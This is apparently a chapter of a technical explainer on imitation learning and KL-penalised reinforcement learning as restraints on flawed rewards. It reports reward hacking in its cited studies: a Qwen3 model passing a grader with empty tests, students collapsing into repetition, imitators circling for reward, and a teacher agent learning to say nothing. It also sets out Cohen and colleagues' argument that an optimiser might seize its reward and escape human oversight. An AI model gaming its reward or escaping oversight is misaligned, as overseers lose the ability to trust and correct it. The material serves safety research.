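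To see why, suppose the demonstrator takes every step in one run, the imitator takes only the first step in the next, and so on until the imitator takes all H steps. Each change gives the imitator one more step, which makes the outcome worse by at most μ, and only if the two would act differently at that step. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

Suppose the hospital delivery robot earns one point for each step it spends on course in a 1,000-step run, and e_own is 0.001. In a wide corridor, the demonstrator could correct any wrong turn within three steps, so μ is 3 and the robot loses at most 3 points on average. The classic quadratic bound allows a loss of up to 500 points at the same error rate.

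If there is an open staircase beside the start of the route, one wrong turn there can lose all 1,000 points, so μ is 1,000 and the bound is the whole run. Labels for pictures of the robot at the bottom of the stairs won't help it finish the delivery. Labels for the moments before the fall can make a fall less likely, but they don't reduce the number of points lost if the robot does fall.

Since μ is a maximum, a single staircase determines its value for the whole building. Designers can lower μ by changing the environment instead of the imitator, for example by putting a gate across the stairs or making the shop's software hold each refund for a day so that the clerk can cancel it.

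For n runs with up to one point per step, Foster and colleagues give a loss proportional to H² log|Π|/n under the older analysis of cloning, and to μH log|Π|/n for DAgger. For the robot in the corridor, the factor multiplying log|Π|/n falls from 1,000,000 to 3,000.

But they also showed that the comparison overstates cloning's loss, which grows only in proportion to H under the conditions of their newer bound. They proved that no interactive method improves on this in general without further assumptions. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on those conditions failing, as they often do. For example, the imitator must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, but a linear formula applied to a tiny image is unlikely to reproduce a person's driving exactly.

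### Asking a person for labels

DAgger's third step is harder for people than it sounds. Someone driving a kart sees at once how it responds and adjusts her steering. When she labels a run that the imitator controls, her steering doesn't affect what she sees, so she can't tell whether she is turning too far. The situations may also be unlike any she has handled. An accountant given a ledger that the imitator has half ruined may want to start again, but that may not be an available action. People's labels are likely to be least reliable in the strangest situations, where the imitator most needs them.

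Letting an untrained imitator act can also be dangerous. Ross and colleagues allow the demonstrator to take control on a random share of steps, which shrinks as training continues. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long when that share was halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the imitator had full control from the second round. Sharing control makes the data more varied but doesn't make training safe, because the imitator may be in control when a pedestrian steps out. Developers of physical systems need a simulator, a low speed, or a supervisor who can intervene at any moment.

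Lastly, Foster and colleagues say that cost can make live access to a demonstrator infeasible. Twenty laps of kart racing require about 20,000 labels. A person can provide them in a little over an hour by labeling at the rate the kart steers, five times a second. A doctor who needs a minute for each answer would take 333 hours to provide the same number. Developers could ask only about situations where the imitator is unsure, but they can then miss mistakes it makes confidently because it relies on a false cue.

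### The same idea in language models

On-policy distillation applies this approach to language models. The student model writes a response, and the teacher model then computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that response.

The teacher can correct the student's own text in two ways. In the label form, the teacher chooses a token at each point and the student learns to predict it. This is DAgger with tokens as actions, and it minimises KL(teacher‖student) on the student's text. In the score form, each of the student's tokens is scored by the probability the teacher assigns it, which minimises KL(student‖teacher).

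A teacher model avoids two of the difficulties of using human teachers. It can process a whole response in one pass, so 20,000 labels take little compute, and a bad draft harms nobody during training. But it still has to label text that it would never have generated.

### Learning from a teacher that makes random mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues asked when it helps to query a demonstrator who is sometimes wrong. They assume that a good demonstrator π* exists, but the learner sees only a noisy version that follows some other distribution ν with probability η:

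$$\pi_\eta(a \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid x) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid x).$$

The goal is to do as well as π* would without mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, cloning needs a number of recordings proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+2), and that no other method limited to recordings can avoid exponential growth. With 1% noise, this factor is 2.8 for runs of 100 steps and about 24,000 for runs of 1,000. The number grows this way because a single mistake can make the rest of a recording useless, and at 1% noise only about one 1,000-step recording in 23,000 contains no noise.

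If the learner instead visits situations itself and asks what to do in each, a bad answer at one step doesn't change what it sees next. When the good demonstrator is deterministic, the corresponding factor is 1/(1 − η)², or about 1.02 at 1% noise, whatever the length of the run. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the number of runs the learner needs can still grow with length, but no faster than the square of the length.

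These results assume that the learner can represent the good demonstrator and, in most of the theorems, that it is given both η and ν. Sriraman and colleagues also prove a result for unknown noise, but only for a deterministic π*. If the noise rate is at most α and no single action receives more than a share ρ of the noise, they require α(1 + ρ) < 1, so the right action must always be more likely than any particular wrong one. The result therefore shows that interaction helps with scattered errors, but it doesn't cover a misconception that 60% of demonstrators share.

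In the first experiment, small models added 31 numbers and wrote down each running total, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after one wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its recordings were entirely correct. Cloning and both standard forms of on-policy distillation failed.

A variant called NAIL reached perfect accuracy. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples its text at random, so it often makes a mistake after which the teacher can't give useful feedback. In NAIL, the student always writes its most likely token while the teacher gives feedback, which keeps more of the text correct. Without noise, however, cloning learned fastest. The test also favours interactive methods, because real teachers often recover from an earlier error.

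The second experiment used school maths problems. At its ordinary setting, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems, and all the interactive methods clearly beat cloning. The researchers then raised the teacher's temperature until its answers were gibberish and it solved none. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation fell to zero accuracy, but the score form of NAIL rose above the student's original 9.09%. A likely reason is that a higher temperature brings the teacher's probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the teacher could still rank tokens.

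### When the student learns to please the teacher

The score form can also go wrong when the teacher writes well but scores badly. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat it as reinforcement learning with the teacher as the source of reward. Each token y_t that the student writes gets the score

$$A_t = \log \pi^{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi^{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

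This is the same difference that underlies supervised fine-tuning in the first section, except that the student now generates the token. The student can therefore earn a score by copying the teacher, because generating tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability raises the first term.

Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of small models on 90 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. In the first pair, the teacher was a version of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion that had only been pretrained.

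| | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

By the end of training, the second student wrote until it reached its length limit, which neither it nor its teacher had often done before. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which settled as smoothly as in the successful run.

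To find the cause, the researchers examined responses that each student had written before distillation. They ranked the responses by the teacher's average score per token and split them into ten equal groups. With the first teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. With the second, accuracy was close to zero even in the top group, while length and repetition increased with the score. One response in that group consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times.

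Averaging probably helps explain such scores. Once a phrase has appeared dozens of times, a language model tends to assign high probability to another repetition. Suppose a response starts with 50 strange tokens that score −3 each, followed by 8,000 repeated tokens that score about 0. Its average is about −0.02, which is higher than the −0.3 average of a sensible 1,000-token solution.

Cui and colleagues tried two repairs without changing the teacher. In one, they ignored every response that reached the length limit when they updated the student. The student began to fail in the same way but recovered, and its average accuracy on AIME and another competition rose from 10.16% to 13.24%. With two larger teachers, the gains were 2.58 and 0.51 points, and with the second of these, accuracy fell on two of the four tests. The rule also misses repetitive responses that stop just short of the limit,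 and the paper shows an example.

The other fix was to start with a student that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. This student rarely wrote repetitive text, so the teacher's score had little repetition to reinforce. It never collapsed and reached 16.38%, though it was also a stronger model to begin with. A round of ordinary cloning can therefore make interactive training safer if the demonstrations don't contain bad habits, such as the empty claims that students learned in *OPD Before RL*.

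The successful runs also relied on what the student could already do. With enough attempts, the original student solved every problem that the researchers could confirm its distilled versions had solved. The comparison isn't even, because the researchers gave the original student extra attempts on the disputed problems. Still, it suggests that the score form mostly changes how often a student does things it already does, good or bad. These experiments cover only small models and maths.

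### Older versions of the same failure

Robotics researchers ran into similar problems with adversarial imitation, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator outputs D, the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, and the imitator trains by reinforcement learning to make D high. Designers don't write the reward by hand, but they still have to choose a formula that turns D into a reward.

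*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reward formula can matter more than the demonstrations. A common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so every extra step can add to the total reward. In the paper's example, the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the run ends. An imitator instead goes from state 2 back to state 1, then returns to state 2 before moving to the goal.

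If the discriminator has fully adapted to this looping imitator, its rewards can be calculated from how often the demonstrator and the imitator take each action. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the actions of both, so D is 1/2 and the reward, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. Moving to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's actions and a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The demonstrator never goes back, so going back earns nothing. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the demonstrator's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44.

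The imitator earns more reward by circling than by copying the demonstrator, like the boat in CoastRunners, even though its only objective is to look like the demonstrator. The opposite formula, log D, is never positive, so the imitator can reduce its losses by ending the run early, for example by falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after a run has ended. The imitator is then rewarded for finishing if the demonstrator finishes too.

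A discriminator can also rely on differences unrelated to the task. As an imitator improves, its movements become harder to tell from a person's, so the discriminator relies more on the remaining differences. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to lift and stack blocks from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. Imitators did worse when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. Adding two stray blocks to the table made standard adversarial imitation fail at lifting.

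Because of these differences, the reward stopped distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. The robots did not exploit the differences, since they couldn't change how their grippers looked. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports the same fault in a later system. When the demonstrator and the imitator had different video backgrounds, the discriminator gave the imitator scores near zero, leaving it almost nothing to learn from.

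Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the first frames of each run, before the task has started. Any difference between the demonstrator and the imitator in those frames must be irrelevant, so they trained the discriminator not to use it. They also cut the imitator's runs short once it began to succeed, so that successful endings remained a sign of the demonstrator. With both changes, the robots matched the human demonstrators on all four of the main tasks, whereas cloning only partly solved one.

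### Choosing between labels and scores

When an imitator learns only from recordings, its behaviour in new situations depends on its inductive bias. Interactive imitation trains its behaviour in more of those situations, but often by using a score that must also be checked. DAgger keeps more of behavioural cloning's protection against specification gaming than other interactive methods do, because it treats the situations in each round as fixed and trains the imitator only on the demonstrator's labels. The imitator therefore isn't rewarded for steering towards situations where the demonstrator is easy to predict, whereas adversarial imitation rewards it for reaching situations that score well.

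Labels still depend on how well the demonstrator judges strange situations. A person who sees "T 10" a hundred times would tell the student to stop, but a language model asked for the next token might continue the pattern. Developers should therefore test a teacher on the student's text before using either form of distillation. Checking the teacher's own answers is not enough, since the second Qwen3 teacher almost never repeated itself.

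Developers who use a score can check that it ranks behaviour they already know is bad, such as a run that circles before finishing or one that ends at once, below a good run. They can also repeat Cui and colleagues' ranking on a few hundred of the student's responses and read the top group. If that group is full of repeated phrases, they need to fix the score or change the student's starting point before training. During training, they should track length, repetition and actual success as well as the loss.

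## Using an imitator to restrain reinforcement learning

Imitation seldom produces a system much better than its demonstrators, so developers often train the imitator further with reinforcement learning. This reintroduces a score for the system to maximise. To limit the damage from a flawed score, developers penalise the new policy for moving away from the imitator, which serves as the base policy.

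### What the penalty should prevent

The usual penalty is the KL divergence. For a new policy π, a proxy reward r and outputs x, such as complete responses, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The number β sets how hard training pushes, so a large β means a weak penalty. In this order, the divergence is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does, as with the robot's occasional slow stack. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the exact solution:

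$$\pi^\star(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, spells out what this means for any two outputs. Training multiplies the odds between them by e raised to β times the difference in their rewards. It can make a rare output common, but it can't create one that the base policy rules out.

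Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple case in which the proxy mistakenly gives bad outputs a higher reward than good ones. If the difference is one point, the formula gives these chances of a bad output after training:

| Chance of a bad output under the base policy | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |

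Developers are unlikely to foresee this by reading the base policy's outputs. Even in the last row, a developer who reads 1,000 of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one.

### How an imitator's uncertainty weakens the penalty

The first row of the table is safe because the base policy completely rules out the bad output. An imitator can seldom do this, which Cohen and colleagues argue makes it an unreliable restraint. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, also wrote the defence of imitation described earlier, which concerned imitators used without further optimisation.

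Suppose the shop's clerk would never pay a large refund to a flagged account, but no recording shows her facing such a request. Without that evidence, a careful imitator gives paying a probability of 1 in 10,000. If developers could penalise distance from the clerk herself, the penalty for making the payment certain would be infinite. Measured from the imitator, it is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Used alone, the imitator would pay once in 10,000 such requests, but an optimiser that earns a bonus for satisfied customers may score higher by paying every time, even after the penalty.

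Cohen and colleagues then argue that simple behaviour in a new situation will incur only a small penalty for departing from the imitator, because an imitator that gives more weight to simple explanations will be especially slow to rule it out. Maximising a reward is simple in this sense, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan can be short even if the plan is elaborate and the search takes enormous computing power. The policies that designers most want to exclude may therefore be among those penalised least.

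Their Proposition 1 shows that a new policy's divergence from a trusted policy can be infinite even when both policies have arbitrarily small divergences from the same base policy. For example, suppose the trusted policy never takes some action, while the base policy takes it 0.5% of the time and otherwise matches the trusted policy. If the new policy is identical to the base policy, then KL(trusted‖base) is about 0.005 and KL(new‖base) is zero, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite. Behaviour cloning makes KL(trusted‖base) small and the penalty limits KL(new‖base), but designers care about KL(new‖trusted).

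Theorem 1 concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator, initially giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The theorem states that once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward, as predicted by the imitator's own model of the world, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining run below a limit. That limit depends on the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the new event and a number calculated from the history and the target reward, plus a small constant.

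To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take any program that explains the demonstrator's past actions and add a clause that makes it search for a high-reward policy once the new event happens. The edited program fits the recordings as well as the original because the event never appears in them. If the clause takes 100 bits, the edited programs keep at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's total weight, however many recordings it is trained on. The KL penalty for switching to the high-reward policy is therefore at most about 69 nats. Spread over a million tokens, that is about 0.00007 nats per token, which would be very hard to notice.

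More recordings help only by making the simplest event that has yet to occur more complex to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it. It also assumes an imitator that weighs every computable explanation, which no real imitator does. Whether a high-reward policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that could take control of its own reward, and such a system might have to escape human oversight to get nearly maximal reward.

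Switching to another measure of distance can make the problem worse. Under a limit on total variation, which adds up the differences in probability, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, played the student and was also the base policy. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

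The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a policy that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 points each time. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because after several empty messages Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget on the same strategy, with moderate success.

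GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of transcript comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer episodes with the same limit on total divergence, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agent sent them more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore set and report the total divergence over a run as well as the average per token.

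A budget of 10 nats would let the agent always do something that the base policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they did not measure how often people do this. If they are right, the agent moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

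The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour its demonstrators would rarely or never show, while diverging little from the imitator's original policy. It does not test whether reward-maximising policies in general are simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The trained policy was a bad teacher, which is far from a catastrophe, and the evidence comes from a few runs in one artificial environment.

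### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its explanations of the demonstrator's behavior. The proposed policy instead keeps a set of plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

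Suppose two explanations of the clerk are equally plausible, and they disagree about a large refund to a flagged account:

| | Pay | Refuse | Refer to manager | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 60% | 10% | 30% | – |
| Explanation B | 0% | 20% | 80% | – |
| Average of the two | 30% | 15% | 55% | – |
| Lowest of the two | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

With the average as the base policy, making the payment certain costs only 1.2 nats. With the lowest probabilities, the cost is infinite.

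As long as the clerk's true policy is in the set of plausible explanations, this imitator never gives an action more probability than she would. So a new policy that stays within some KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the clerk. Designers can make the true policy as likely as they want to stay in the set, but only by keeping less plausible explanations too. With more explanations, there is more disagreement among them, so the imitator asks for help more often.

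The chance of asking falls over time. The theory guarantees that the cubes of these chances have a finite sum over an unlimited run, but this still permits a chance of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in a million steps. Somebody has to be available to answer them, and some agents, such as a delivery robot on a staircase, may not be able to wait.

Nobody has built this imitator in full, because considering so many explanations takes too much computation. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of explanations, but all of them might miss the same one. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible. They also acknowledge that restraining inhuman behaviour may rule out useful plans that no human would think of.

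### Spreading probability on purpose

Other researchers want the imitator to put more probability on actions it has not seen, so that later reinforcement learning can try them. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proved that ordinary cloning can leave out actions the demonstrator uses, and that reinforcement learning starting from the resulting policy may then never match her performance, however long it runs.

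Their remedy accounts for uncertainty about how the demonstrator would act. If a situation offers four actions and the data contains one recording of it, ordinary cloning gives the recorded action a probability of 100%. Averaging over all the ways the demonstrator might behave, each assumed equally likely before seeing the data, gives that action 40% and each of the others 20%. After 1,000 recordings that all show the same action, these probabilities become 99.7% and 0.1%. The method mixes a little of this average into the cloned policy, so the policy explores when there are few recordings of a situation and copies the demonstrator more closely as recordings accumulate.

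In robotics, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained several networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measured how much their predictions differed. They then added noise to each recorded action in proportion to that disagreement, and trained the imitator on the noisy actions. On 16 simulated tasks, the imitator initially succeeded about as often as one trained by ordinary cloning (23.5% versus 22.2%). They then ran each policy 2,000 times, trained a network to predict which actions lead to success, and had the policy sample several actions and take the one the network rated highest. Success rose to 63.4% for their method and 36.3% for ordinary cloning. Adding the same amount of noise to every action gave 47.6%.

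In a test with a real robot arm, 100 practice runs with the method raised success at putting corn in a pot to 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 for ordinary behavioral cloning.

Both this method and the imitator that asks for help respond to disagreement about the demonstrator. Wagenmaker and colleagues make the uncertain actions more probable, while Cohen and colleagues make them less probable. If the base policy gives an action a probability of 20%, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the base, so a base policy that is good for exploration is a poor restraint. The robot experiments rewarded completing the task and did not test for reward hacking. Designers can use the wider policy if a robot arm works in a cage and a reliable sensor confirms success, but if the policy controls refunds, each experiment with an unfamiliar action may lose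 money.

### Limiting every action instead of the average

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an older proposal by Jessica Taylor, one of the institute's researchers. Her quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy ever takes.

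A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so expected harm can rise at most 1/q-fold. Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 times and the proxy ranks that action first. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser takes it 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(100), or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of the same size would also allow a policy that takes the disastrous action 57% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The limit applies to an average over actions, so an optimiser can use all of the allowed divergence to make one action more likely.

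Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. If the demonstrator's actions have an average hidden cost of k that the proxy leaves out, then

$$\text{expected true reward} \;\ge\; \text{expected proxy reward} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the clerk's decisions cause £2 of unrecorded losses per request, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may cause up to £20. Designers would need a proxy gain of more than £18 per request to be sure of doing better than the clerk. The guarantee assumes that the proxy only overstates the true reward. Carey shows that if the proxy can also understate the true reward by any amount, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

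He tested the idea on three control tasks and games with flawed rewards, training imitators on the highest-scoring human runs. Quantilisers did better than reinforcement learning in all three. In Hopper, where the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, copying the top 1% of runs was also substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two, quantilisers were somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. The imitators learned from a limited number of runs and copied them imperfectly, which the theory does not account for.

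The bound also depends on what counts as an action. Carey ranks whole runs, but if designers apply q = 0.5 separately at each of ten steps, a bad sequence could become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses tasks with many steps, and its bounds depend heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where designers would get a trusted base policy, and warns that adjusting the risk level can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. An imitator is an obvious candidate, but it is uncertain about what the clerk would do. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a forbidden payment that the clerk would never make, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may make that payment 1% of the time.

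### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Small changes in each action can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for people with diabetes, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities at each step, so a penalty on actions stays small. But over time, patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

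Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new and base policies. They use the χ² divergence, which rises much faster than KL when the new policy produces combinations that are rare under the base policy. If a combination occurs with frequency μ under the new policy and μ_base under the base policy, χ² is the average of μ/μ_base under the new policy, minus one.

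Their theorem assumes that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ in the combinations that the base policy meets. If Δ is the new policy's improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the new policy spends all its time in combinations it meets five times as often as the base policy, so χ² is 4. If the proxy improves by two standard deviations, the true reward must improve by at least one standard deviation. If the proxy improves by less than 1.2 standard deviations, the theorem doesn't rule out that the true reward has fallen.

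The table shows true rewards in four simulated environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
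| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst results, but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic simulator and none in glucose control. The broader penalty did better in all four settings, though it achieved little of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulator.

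Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward among those Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Designers often can't measure true reward so freely. The broader penalty also relies on a discriminator network's estimate of the divergence, which can be wrong, as in adversarial imitation. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The difference should matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but the researchers did not test those.

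### The price of a strong penalty

A KL penalty can work very well if designers accept less improvement. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The flawed grader accepted any test function the model wrote, provided it ran without an error, so an empty test earned full marks. The researchers counted a response as a hack if it exploited this flaw and its solution was wrong.

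| Training | Correct solutions | Hacks | Hacks when the prompt forbids them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the hacks, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under all four prompts in the study. Zhao and colleagues report results for only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have kept more of the accuracy gain from training without one. That gain is uncertain, because accuracy without a penalty varied by about six points between runs.

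The last row shows their own method. They trained the model with a prompt that described it as a programmer, but applied the penalty only to its behaviour without that prompt. The penalty left the model free to change under the training prompt, yet hacking almost disappeared there too. They suggest that discouraging the exploit elsewhere made the model less likely to stumble on it during training. They tested only one small model and one exploit, and the method would need testing on hacks that the base model already commits.

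Any KL penalty restrains an exploit less if the base policy already uses it often. To always use an exploit that the base policy uses once in a million attempts, the trained policy must diverge from it by 13.8 nats. If the base policy has copied hacks at the 1.2% rate found in the Countdown-Code demonstrations, the required divergence is only 4.4 nats.

Sometimes no penalty strength works well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested the kind of penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. When good behaviour was far from the base policy, a penalty strong enough to stop hacking often also stopped the policy from improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off for KL penalties. Staying near the policy whose outputs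 were used to build the proxy keeps the proxy accurate, but limits what the new policy can learn.

*MONA* (2025) adds that KL distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. Changing one digit of the account number in a refund letter may add far fewer nats of KL distance than rewriting the letter in a different style.

### What to measure

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers should list known bad actions and measure how likely the imitator is to take them in new situations. The shop could invent large refund requests from flagged accounts, and a programming team could use unfamiliar tasks with editable tests. Sampling is a poor way to measure these probabilities because a result of 0%, as in the first row of the coding table, can't distinguish a hack that occurs once in 10,000 attempts from one that occurs once in a million, even though making the second certain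 takes 4.6 more nats.

With a language model, developers can write out the bad response and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. They should try several wordings, because a likely action can still have a very low probability of being expressed in one exact sentence. They should also score whole sequences, since silence was unlikely under Mixtral only at the start. If the action's total probability is p, making it certain incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/p) nats. Developers can compare this with β times the extra reward the action would earn to estimate roughly whether the penalty will prevent it.

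Developers should then train with a strong penalty, weaken it in small steps and measure the true reward at each step. Small steps are needed because failure can come suddenly. In the first table, increasing β from 5 to 10 raises the chance of a bad output from 1.5% to 69%. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, the penalty is already too weak.

If the true reward requires expert labels, Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend that experts mainly label outputs that a model optimised on the proxy would produce, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. In their simple case, suppose 100 bad outputs have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base policy, and each label corrects the proxy only for the output labelled. After 700,000 labelled samples from the base policy, about 50 of the bad outputs would remain uncorrected on average, and strong optimisation would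 find them. With their sampling method, about 1,540 labels would be enough to correct all 100 with 95% probability.
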